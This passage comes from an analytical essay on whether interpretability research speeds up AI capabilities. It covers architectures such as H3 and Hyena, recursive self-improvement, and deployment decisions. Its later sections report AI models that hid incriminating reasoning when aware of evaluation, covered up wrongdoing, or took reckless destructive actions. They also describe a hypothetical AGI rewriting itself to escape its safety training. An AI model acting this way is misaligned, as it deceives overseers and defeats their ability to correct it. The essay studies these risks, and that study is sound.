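| H3 | *N* log *N* | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | *N*² in two layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | *N*² in two layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap, and with two attention layers it beat the transformer. The team then trained versions of this hybrid with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a standard text collection, compared with 5.7 for another group's transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

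Interpretability deserves only part of the credit. A 2016 paper on a different kind of memory had already used associative recall as a test. Olsson's group added a reason to think that such a simple skill mattered for real language. The hybrids' results also make interpretability's contribution look smaller. On its own, H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points, but the difference was 0.2 once both designs had two ordinary attention layers, which apparently supplied most of what the new layer was designed to supply. Much of the H3 paper is about FlashConv, a way to run these models efficiently on AI chips. The team considered FlashConv critical for training at the billion-parameter scale, and it owed nothing to induction heads.

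### Hyena

Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues relied on interpretability more openly in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They drew on research into the mechanisms inside transformers to build tests of recall, counting, simple arithmetic and other skills, and made the tests harder by using longer strings and more symbols. From the results they picked out three properties of attention to preserve: what it does depends on the input, its number of parameters doesn't grow with the length of the text, and it can connect any two points in the text.

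A Hyena layer repeats one step several times:

*zₙ*₊₁ = *xₙ* × (*hₙ* ∗ *zₙ*)

The ∗ is a convolution, which blends the whole text so far using a learned filter *hₙ*. The result is then multiplied by *xₙ*, another learned version of the input, to select what matters at each position. H3 is roughly the case with two steps. The compute required again grows with the number of steps times *N* log *N*.

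On strings of 30,000 symbols, a two-layer Hyena network scored 100% on associative recall, while a two-layer transformer scored 32.4%. At 131,000 symbols, Hyena still scored 97.2%, while H3 scored 0.6%. The results on real language were more modest. With 355 million parameters, Hyena nearly matched a transformer's perplexity (9.2 against 9.1) using about 18% less computation, but smaller Hyena models saved almost no computation. Hyena ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but was slower on texts below about 4,000 tokens.

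The match with transformers did not hold up well. In December 2023, Simran Arora and colleagues at Stanford, including Michael Poli, who had led the work on Hyena, trained 17 models and found that designs of this kind still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. They traced 82% of the gap to recall, the skill the toy tests were supposed to measure. The tests required only one recall, at the end of a string, whereas ordinary text requires many at unpredictable points. The idea from interpretability had identified the right weakness, but the test based on it was too easy to show whether anyone had fixed it. Arora's group found this by sorting a model's errors on real text, which requires no knowledge of its internals.

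### What became of these designs

*Interpretability externalities case study*, the essay that set off much of the debate about H3, called it unlikely that this type of design would become the state of the art. That prediction still holds for H3 and Hyena themselves. Hyena's biggest success has been in biology. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a 2025 model with up to 40 billion parameters that reads and writes DNA, uses a descendant of Hyena because genomes are so long that attention requires too much computation.

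H3 led to a more important design, Mamba, which Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead designers, published with Albert Gu in December 2023. Mamba's basic block simplified H3's and made what the network remembers depend on the input. Gu and Dao again used a test based on induction heads, and a Mamba network trained on strings of 256 symbols still passed it on strings of a million. Several companies later combined Mamba layers with a few attention layers in their models, including AI21's Jamba, IBM's Granite 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear replaced three out of every four attention layers with layers of a related design, and Moonshot tested its version on a harder form of associative recall.

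Chan remarked in 2023 that no advance credited to interpretability had kept its advantage as models grew. That claim needs some revision, at least for models with published designs, because companies have trained Mamba hybrids at large scale and sold them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal too little about their strongest models for outsiders to know whether those models contain layers like Mamba's.

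The evidence is consistent with induction heads having given one family of designs a head start of some months, but it is hard to reconcile with a head start of years. State space models came out of the mathematics of signal processing, and Gu was improving them before Olsson's group published. Someone would have noticed that they were bad at recall, since the failure shows up in ordinary text. There were also other ways to handle long texts. Dao himself had released FlashAttention in 2022, which computes ordinary attention while moving much less data inside the chip, and developers adopted it far more widely than H3. As a commenter on the case study argued, if there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more may hardly help.

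### Attention sinks

A later finding about model internals reached a widely used model more directly. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues at MIT, Meta and elsewhere tried to let chatbots carry on very long conversations by keeping only the recent words in memory. The models broke down as soon as the first few words dropped out. The researchers plotted where attention went and saw that many heads gave a large share of it to the first word, whatever that word was. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no earlier word is relevant. Keeping four of these "attention sinks" in memory solved the problem.

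OpenAI built a related remedy into gpt-oss, the pair of open models it released in August 2025. Ordinary attention gives word *i*, with score *sᵢ*, the weight

*wᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

and gpt-oss adds a learned number *b* for each head:

*wᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*b*) + Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*))

When three words all score 0, ordinary attention gives each a weight of one third. Adding exp(*b*) = 27 to the denominator reduces each weight to one thirtieth, so the three words together get only a tenth of the head's attention.

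OpenAI's model card compares the change to attention sinks and to "off-by-one" attention. The programmer Evan Miller had proposed off-by-one attention a couple of months before Xiao's paper, by reasoning about the formula, which makes it harder to credit the change to Xiao's paper alone. Alibaba's Qwen team found a different remedy by experiment. It compared about 30 ways of adding a gate to attention and chose the one that worked best, which Qwen3-Next uses. When the team looked inside the model, the sinks had mostly gone. Since all three approaches led to remedies within about two years, Xiao's finding was useful, but little would probably have changed without it. The finding also came from people who looked at attention weights to solve an engineering problem, which is far from reverse-engineering a network.

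### Citations and a survey

Individual cases can mislead, since people remember the striking ones. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (*From Insights to Actions*, 2024) looked for the influence of interpretability research across natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. They built a network of 185,384 papers around two leading conferences from 2018 to 2023 and surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability or analysis.

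Researchers who studied citations found that papers on interpretability and analysis were well cited, mostly by papers on other subjects. Of the outside papers that relied heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability and analysis papers, more than a third proposed new methods, which is evidence that people use this research to build things. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers on other subjects did not rely heavily on any interpretability or analysis paper, and the researchers concluded that such work probably did not drive the most influential models and methods.

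Most respondents agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without this research, but most did not think progress would have been impossible. Respondents who worked on the research rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did, perhaps because they know its limits better or because outsiders read only the best of it. Respondents thought it mattered most for bias and reasoning. Thirty-one percent called it unimportant for engineering large language models, a higher share than for any other area in the survey.

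These findings probably overstate the influence of interpretability in the sense that matters here, because Mosbach and colleagues included any work that aims at a deeper understanding of a model's behaviour. Two of their examples of influence are datasets that test models for stereotypes and research on the worked examples people put in prompts, neither of which involves looking inside a network. But the study may also understate that influence, because its conference papers leave out much of mechanistic interpretability, which researchers often publish on company blogs and forums, as Anthropic did with induction heads. The survey also provides little evidence about what the companies building the strongest models find useful, since 41% of respondents were PhD students and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research.

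### What the record is evidence of

Dan Hendrycks has argued that interpretability research has had almost no capability spillover. In an online exchange, he challenged a critic to name one substantial advance in the state of the art that such research had decisively influenced, and someone suggested Hyena. On the evidence above, Hyena doesn't meet that standard, but the standard excludes any contribution that was merely helpful. Hendrycks also wanted people to settle such questions by measurement, using his test for differential progress. The test works well for a tool, but it would have missed the contribution of induction heads research to H3, because that research improved no model's scores and other people produced the gain nine months later.

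Neel Nanda reached a similar conclusion in the discussion of H3. He thought interpretability was reasonably far from being dangerous, and that the value of a thriving academic field outweighed some spillover into capabilities. He welcomed capabilities researchers switching to interpretability, and he told newcomers to worry less because a first project is very unlikely to have much effect in either direction.

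One reply is that citations and model designs are the wrong place to look for interpretability's influence. In another online argument, one participant pointed out that university machine learning courses often assign Chris Olah's articles, and said that anyone trying to build AGI as fast as possible would want to hire him. An opponent answered that courses use the articles because they are interesting and well presented, and that engineers learn more from advice on debugging and software libraries. A third person noted that much of Olah's work concerned image models, which it had not improved, or older language models that transformers had since replaced. The first participant replied that people still describe language models in terms from that work, with simple detectors feeding into more complex concepts.

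The two main opponents discussed a bet on whether any of Olah's interpretability articles would make a top-ten reading list for engineers. The sceptic put the odds against it at about four to one. Olah's defender wanted odds of two to one before betting on it, and so also thought it would probably not happen. The survey by Mosbach and colleagues gives some support to the idea of diffuse influence, since 65% of respondents outside the field said this research had changed how they think about what models can and cannot do. We don't know whether it made them better at building models, and this would be very hard to measure.

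A critic in the H3 discussion argued instead that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment as in capabilities, while far more papers used it to pursue capabilities. Others answered with examples of alignment improvements, such as steering methods and techniques for editing the facts a model has stored. The number of attempts at least shows what people try to do with published findings, even when the attempts fail.

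The shortage of successes is weaker evidence about the future than it seems, because for most of this period the tools could explain very little. Suppose someone gives even odds to two views: that interpretability will yield large capability gains once it works well, and that it never will. With weak tools, the chance of a major gain by now might be 10% under the first view and 5% under the second. Seeing none should lower the probability of the first view only from 50% to about 49%. If good tools had been in wide use for years, and the chance of a major gain under the first view had been 80%, seeing none would lower that view's probability to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but the argument doesn't depend on them. It also applies to safety, where strong benefits may depend on the same improvement in the tools.

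Interpretability tools are better now than when Hendrycks and Nanda made their case. Potts wrote in August 2025 that the number of success stories was rising fast, and Goodfire has since used probes to make a training reward about 90 times cheaper. If the next few years produce no more than the last few, that will be much stronger evidence for their case. But companies may keep the most valuable findings to themselves, so outsiders will have to allow for unreported gains.

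## Interpretability as an input to AI systems that improve themselves

In every case so far, from H3 to attention sinks, a person studied a network's internals and used the findings to decide what to build. AI agents could take over both jobs. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design better AI systems, which then work on the next design. Some people in AI safety fear that interpretability would help this process more than it has helped human engineers, because an agent could examine millions of features in the time a research team takes to examine a few.

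### The steps of the loop

An agent would search the internals of a model, perhaps a copy of itself, for a flaw or for an ability that the model has but doesn't use. It would then change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), architecture or training data, and test the result. The improved model would then repeat the process.

Suppose an agent uses interpretability tools to discover that a model debugging software represents several possible causes of a bug but checks only the first. The agent writes training examples that reward checking the others, and the retrained model fixes more bugs. The new model can also fix more bugs in the interpretability tools, so the second round of improvement may go faster than the first.

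To read a model, an agent needs its weights, which the developer has, and accurate descriptions of its activity, which are harder to get. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produce readable descriptions but invent some details. Choosing what to change is harder still, because the agent has to know which of millions of features is limiting the model's performance. Goodfire's hallucination experiment gives one example of an ability the model wasn't using. Gemma's false claims could be detected more accurately from its internal activity than from the ratings it gave when asked.

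Researchers can already make some targeted changes to models. Barez and colleagues describe ROME, which finds and rewrites the weights that store a particular fact, and PISCES, which removes a concept such as bomb-making while preserving general ability. Both replace or delete something a person has specified, which is much narrower than making a model more capable in general. Changes are easy to test wherever a good benchmark exists.

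Repeating the process may be the hardest part. In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, McGrath says that perhaps the most difficult problem for interpretability during training is that the meaning of a model's components drifts as the model learns, so the tools go out of date. An agent that kept changing a model would have to keep redoing its analysis of the components, which would take computation each time.

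Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues at MIT came close to a complete round of automated improvement in 2024, on a small scale. They built MAIA, an agent that shows images to a network and works out what its neurons respond to. They gave it a network that had learned to recognise dog breeds partly from the backgrounds of the photos. MAIA picked 22 of the 512 neurons in the last layer that seemed to respond to the dogs themselves. A classifier that used only those neurons identified about 84% of dogs correctly against new backgrounds, compared with 73% for one that used all 512. But the researchers chose the flaw and trained the new classifier themselves.

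Even a self-improvement loop that works may level off. If the first round raises an agent's research ability by *g* and each later round adds *k* times as much as the one before, the total gain approaches *g*/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. A first gain of 10% with *k* = 0.5 therefore leads to a total gain of no more than 20%. If *k* is 1.5, the fifth round alone adds about 50 percentage points. *k* would probably fall because agents find the obvious flaws first, though it could rise if better agents find subtler ones. Nobody has measured *k* for changes based on interpretability.

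### An AI with a map of itself

The 2023 essay *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* assumes that *k* can exceed 1 and describes an extreme version of the loop. Its author took down an earlier draft after a reader warned that it might give someone the idea, but published this expanded version once OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons.

The essay describes a hypothetical AGI that understands its own internals well enough to write down the algorithms it runs on. It could then replace parts of its network with ordinary code, which is easier to reason about than billions of weights, and improve that code directly. It would need only its weights and something like pen and paper, rather than today's enormous training runs. The tools that people had built to inspect it would guide it in rewriting itself. The author expects its safety training to fail at that point because its new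 abilities would give it ways around that training.

The author says the weakest assumption is that the resulting code would run efficiently, since today's chips already do a network's arithmetic very well. Another reason for doubt is that the short programs Huang and colleagues extracted from small networks only imitated those networks.

The essay also assumes that fully understanding one AI might teach people little about how to align it. One reader objected that interpretability should at least let people detect undesirable goals as they form. The author replied that a network probably contains no explicit statement of its goals, and that abilities would grow too fast for such checks to keep up. The first claim has some support, because auditors still usually fail to find even a motive researchers planted. The second depends on the rapid growth that the essay is trying to establish.

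The author thought automating interpretability was still good in 2023, but wanted laboratories to stop AI from reading its own weights before it became capable enough to use them. The author would still accept narrow interpretability tools. A commenter pointed out that alignment researchers usually imagine a separate AI tool inspecting the system, but expected companies to give the system those tools too if doing so made it more capable.

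Developers have since done the opposite, and Anthropic now has copies of Claude describe one another's activity as a safety technique. Controlling who can change the weights may be a more practical safeguard. A model that can describe its own activity cannot rewrite itself unless someone also lets it edit its weights or run training. However, a company that has automated most of its research may routinely grant that permission.

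### Agents that explain neurons and circuits

Work at OpenAI in 2023 set the pattern for automated interpretability. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and proposed an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers compared the prediction with the real activity. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

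Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits in the same year. Their program selected 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small as important for comparing two years. Experts had already found all 68 by hand, so the program reproduced known results. Barez and colleagues report that more recent systems also explain what the parts of a circuit do, and combine feature discovery with auditing and intervention.

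Anthropic's hidden-motive test gives a better idea of what agents could do in 2026. Its automated auditor usually failed even with the best tools, so an agent could not safely redesign a model based on one explanation. But an agent looking for capability gains can tolerate more errors than an auditor can. If nine out of ten explanations are wrong, the agent can try the changes suggested by all ten and keep the one that raises the benchmark score, as long as experiments are cheap enough.

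Barez and colleagues worry about removing people from the interpretability process. Human investigators tend to make different mistakes, while a model that explains every feature may make the same mistake millions of times. Its reports can also look more thorough than they are, since language models may leave out negative results or produce whatever researchers seem to want to hear. If automated interpretability improves the models that then do the interpreting, errors can reinforce themselves, and the scores used to judge explanations may rise without anyone understanding the model better.

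The survey rates robustness to deception as low for automated interpretability and high for complete reverse-engineering. It proposes that experts review a random sample of explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks flagged. Auditors would also plant features designed to fool the system, and regulators would treat an unchecked explanation as a hypothesis. These precautions are sensible, but 5% of the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet is 1.5 million explanations, which would take one person about 12 years of full-time work to review at one minute each.

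A safety proposal can closely resemble the self-improvement loop. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) describes a planned system that would let an expert in a field such as medicine ask why a model behaves as it does, get an explanation in familiar terms and order a targeted correction, all without needing to understand AI. The system is a form of oversight because a person decides what counts as a fault. If an agent decided this from benchmark scores instead, much of the same software could make the model more capable.

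### Faster research without looking inside

An AI can also improve AI by writing code and running experiments, as most engineers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. In one test, models made a small training program run faster without studying any network's internals. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so they don't measure how much faster real training becomes.

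The 2023 essay acknowledged that better hardware and architectures could also bring rapid improvement. AI-driven research now appears to be speeding up AI progress substantially. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 investigating this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

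METR's main estimate is a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

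METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. Human interpretability research would be part of that 0.2, along with every other human contribution. But interpretability research done by AI agents would count towards the 0.8, so the split doesn't limit how much interpretability contributed.

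No public account of the speed-up seems to credit interpretability with any of it. Anthropic's essay attributes the company's faster work to Claude's coding, experiments and improving research judgment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, forecasts for a future model, and analyses of how much AI was helping. The list has no separate entry for interpretability, but a finding about a model's internals could have improved the results of pretraining or reinforcement learning without anyone recording its source.

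METR says Anthropic also redacted most of what METR's staff found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of an earlier jump in capabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic attributing the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but would not publish details of their advances, so it is unclear whether interpretability contributed to them. Its known contributions are minor, such as tracing Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to answer in the wrong language to its training data.

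AI may already be speeding up AI research enough to reach a level that Anthropic treats as a warning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had just said in a securities filing that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thought based on METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

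This evidence counts against the idea that AI systems need interpretability to improve themselves. If agents speed up trial and error, an interpretability finding also gives a smaller head start. For example, if engineers would have found a better training method by trial and error in six months, learning it today from interpretability saves six months. If agents double the pace of trial and error, it saves only three.

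On the other hand, when agents can run almost any experiment, choosing the right ones matters more. Anthropic says people are still better at this, although the gap is narrowing. It took 129 research sessions in which a person had made a poor decision and had models suggest what to do at that point. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the person's decision 64% of the time. When the person's decision was good, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. An agent that could see why a model was failing might choose better experiments than one that saw only the score. This is probably the most realistic way for interpretability to speed up AI self-improvement.

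### Goodfire's statement and automated safety research

Goodfire's plan for intentional design, in which a supervising model chooses what another model learns, would put interpretability directly into a self-improvement loop. But McGrath wrote in February 2026 that he did not want to create superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, and that Goodfire was not trying to. The company wants to extract scientific knowledge from specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That requires interpretability tools and agents that can use them, not a general superintelligence.

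The statement is clear about Goodfire's intentions, but it can't bind a future owner or other companies that use Goodfire's published methods. McGrath also expects interpretability agents to become very strong and plans to invest substantially in them. An agent that can work out what a biology model has learned about genes may need little modification to study a language model.

McGrath hopes to reserve those agents for testing models before release, but automation could also help safety in other ways. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* gives three options for superintelligence, which are not building it, relying on less capable automated researchers to find better safety methods, or deploying it without fully reliable safeguards. Automated researchers might revive the ambitious interpretability that DeepMind and Anthropic have scaled back, since one of its main problems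 is how much work it takes.

Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can do safety research by having them work on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computation. The result did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

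Those scoring rules matter because agents make the most progress where they can measure it. Capabilities research has plenty of benchmarks, but audits of real models can't be scored the same way, because nobody knows for certain whether a real model is hiding something. McGrath sees it as an advantage of intentional design that interpretability tools can be measured by whether they make training produce the intended result. If so, agents may improve the use of interpretability in training faster than its use in audits.

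Audits may matter most when AI models build their successors. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could then become more common and harder to understand. To make auditing as easy to automate, researchers would need many more tests like the hidden-motive one, with faults varied enough that an agent can't succeed just by learning which faults people tend to plant.

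## Whether interpretability speeds deployment by making AI seem trustworthy

Interpretability could also speed up AI without making any model more capable. An explanation of how a model works may make a bank, a hospital or the developer's own managers trust it more. They might then use it where they had held back, and the extra revenue would pay for stronger models.

Whether this would be bad depends partly on whether people's confidence is justified. Suppose a hospital adopts a diagnostic model because researchers have correctly shown that it responds to tumours rather than to labels printed on the scans. Patients benefit, and that may outweigh the harm of slightly faster AI progress. If the researchers were wrong, the developer earns just as much, but the hospital takes on a risk it doesn't know about.

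### What lenders have to explain

Amodei gives mortgage assessment as his example of a market closed to unexplained models. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific main reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to name factors they actually scored. But a lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason.

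One accepted method compares the rejected applicant with people who only just qualified. Suppose those people average 40 points for payment history and 25 for length of residence, and the applicant has 15 and 20. The applicant is 25 points short on payment history and five short on residence, so the lender lists payment history first. A neural network doesn't award separate points, but a lender can estimate a factor's effect without knowing the model's internals by changing one entry in the application and running the model again.

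Showing that the estimate is accurate is harder. CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) told lenders not to use algorithms so complex that they could not give accurate reasons. It also said that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check them. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer-law centre. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's bulletin, lists the guidance on AI credit models among them. The Act and its regulation still apply.

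In April 2026, US bank regulators also replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of financial models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so quickly, and that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. It therefore sets no requirement that a better explanation of a language model could satisfy.

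In Europe, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary of the EU high court's ruling, says the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the process used and how. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might help the company meet this duty, but handing over the algorithm would not. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that high-risk AI systems play in such decisions. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the main rules for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The delay may limit what the new right achieves before then.

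None of these rules requires anyone to reverse-engineer a network. They are hardest to satisfy when a language model reads a whole file of bank statements and letters, because changing one word at a time reveals little about why the model decided as it did, and the reasons it writes may not be the real ones. An interpretability tool that could check those reasons might let lenders use language models this way. But lenders can already satisfy the rules with simpler models, so the market that the rules close to language models is much smaller than lending as a whole.

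People often say that doctors will not accept an unexplained model. Lipton (2017) complained in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that few of the researchers who repeated this had asked doctors what they wanted. Regulators, at least, often accept good test results instead of an explanation. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of them built on neural networks that nobody can fully explain.

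### Whether explanations make people follow AI

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. People were more likely to accept advice that came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was right, and the explanations did not make people and AI more accurate as a team. In a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered questions with help from a language model, and explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

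Explanations may do little to protect experts from bad AI advice. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heat maps of the X-ray regions it had used. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia because a patient was over 80. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-rays, but few clinicians seem to have taken this as a warning.

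Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model whose workings were either hidden or fully visible. People who saw inside a simple model could predict its outputs better but did not follow it more closely, which counts against the first step of the chain. They were also worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at.

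In five other studies with 731 people, mostly involving mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced reliance on an AI's wrong answers when they made checking an answer much less work than solving the problem. A bank employee can check whether an applicant missed three payments, but almost nobody outside the developer can check whether a feature in a language model represents honesty. Trust in mechanistic findings will therefore depend mostly on who reports them. These experiments also measured single decisions by individuals, so they are weaker evidence about a company that compares products for months or a board deciding whether to release a model.

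### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Some of the many measurements had matched by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem with deeper causes.

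In one experiment, researchers replaced the learned weights of BERT, an early language model, with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged its internal activity over each sentence. Although the randomized network had learned nothing, several of the main patterns in that activity correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than expected. The likely reason is that words such as "awful" already indicate sentiment, and random weights scramble the words without erasing all the differences between them. A researcher who didn't know the weights were random might have reported that BERT understood sentiment.

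Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find plausible features in random networks, and circuit-search methods to find plausible circuits in them. Méloux and colleagues propose repeating every analysis on an untrained copy of the network and comparing the results. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They consider it a very weak test, because a trained network can often produce the same behaviour in several ways, and incompatible explanations may then fit the evidence equally well.

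That has already happened with small networks trained on a type of abstract algebra. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers published an explanation of these networks in 2023, others called it incomplete in 2024 and offered a different one, and a third group found in 2025 that both were incomplete. The work was careful, and the networks were far simpler than a chatbot. A company that had released a product because of the first explanation would have had no warning that it was incomplete.

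Barez and colleagues consider false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. In their hypothetical example, a team reports that it found no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computation. Suppose the team had put the chance of such a circuit at 20%, the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and the team would certainly have noticed it in the part it examined. Finding nothing should then lower the estimate only to about 15%, but a manager who hears "no deception circuit" may lower it to almost zero. Barez and colleagues therefore want reports to state what share of the model the researchers examined and which tools they used.

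Some overstated results are harder to spot, because a clean report looks the same whether the model is safe or the tool has failed. A sparse autoencoder can accurately reproduce a model's activity using a different method from the model's own, so a circuit missing from the autoencoder may still exist in the model. A tool can also stop working without an error message, for example when users write in slang that wasn't in the data used to build it.

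### Releases in 2025 and 2026

Developers' decisions about their own models are better evidence of interpretability's effects on deployment. Developers publish system cards, which report on a model's tests and increasingly include interpretability findings. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 despite its audit's findings about the model's awareness of being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, analyzed the model's internals at length, including in two cases where it had covered up wrongdoing. Anthropic still called it the company's best-aligned model on essentially every measure. The company decided against a general release largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Earlier, Anthropic had for the first time delayed a model's wide internal use for a 24-hour alignment review.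 The model passed, and staff began using an early version on February 24.

Two months later Anthropic released a stronger model to the public as Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model internally represented these actions as transgressive. The company still judged the overall alignment risk to be low. A set of classifiers made general release possible by detecting requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and passing them to a weaker model. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer this level of capability to everyone once such safeguards were strong enough.

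This is a clear case of safety research making deployment possible, and interpretability may have contributed. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers had described classifiers that cost much less to run because they use probes on the model's internal activity. If Fable 5's classifiers work the same way, interpretability helped bring a more capable model to the public sooner. It would have done so by blocking misuse rather than by making the model look understandable.

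OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had become harder to understand. The company slowed the release to add safety tests because the model could potentially break into well-protected systems without human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported from the system card that Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. This suggests that a lack of insight into a model's reasoning is not a strong barrier to release.

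There is no clear public example of an interpretability finding that delayed a release or persuaded a company to go ahead with one, though companies may have used such findings privately to settle doubts. By contrast, models' dangerous hacking abilities have visibly changed when and how companies release them.

### When inspection opens a release and when it stops one

Better inspection can keep a company from releasing a dangerous model as well as help it release a safe one. Which effect is larger depends on what the company would have done without the inspection.

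Suppose a company releases a model only if it puts the chance of serious misalignment at 5% or less. It has 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, but it cannot tell which ones. As far as it knows, each has a 10% chance of being dangerous, so it releases none. It then gets a tool that catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. The tool flags eight models, and two of the remaining 92 are dangerous, or about 2%. The company now releases all 92. By its own standard, it is right to trust them. The public gets 90 good models, but also two dangerous ones that the company would not have released without the tool.

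Now suppose only four of the 100 models are dangerous. Without the tool, the company would release all 100, so inspection can only lower the risk. The tool reduces the expected number of dangerous releases from four to 0.8.

For misalignment, the releases of 2025 and 2026 look more like the second case. Companies released models despite signs that the models recognised tests or took reckless actions, so a better tool would mostly have given them reasons to hold models back. Hacking is closer to the first case, because Anthropic was holding back a model until it had better safeguards. Misalignment could also move closer to the first case. Amodei expects scans of a model's internals to become a key part of testing and deploying the most capable systems. If companies begin holding back models until they pass such scans, better scans will also lead to more releases.

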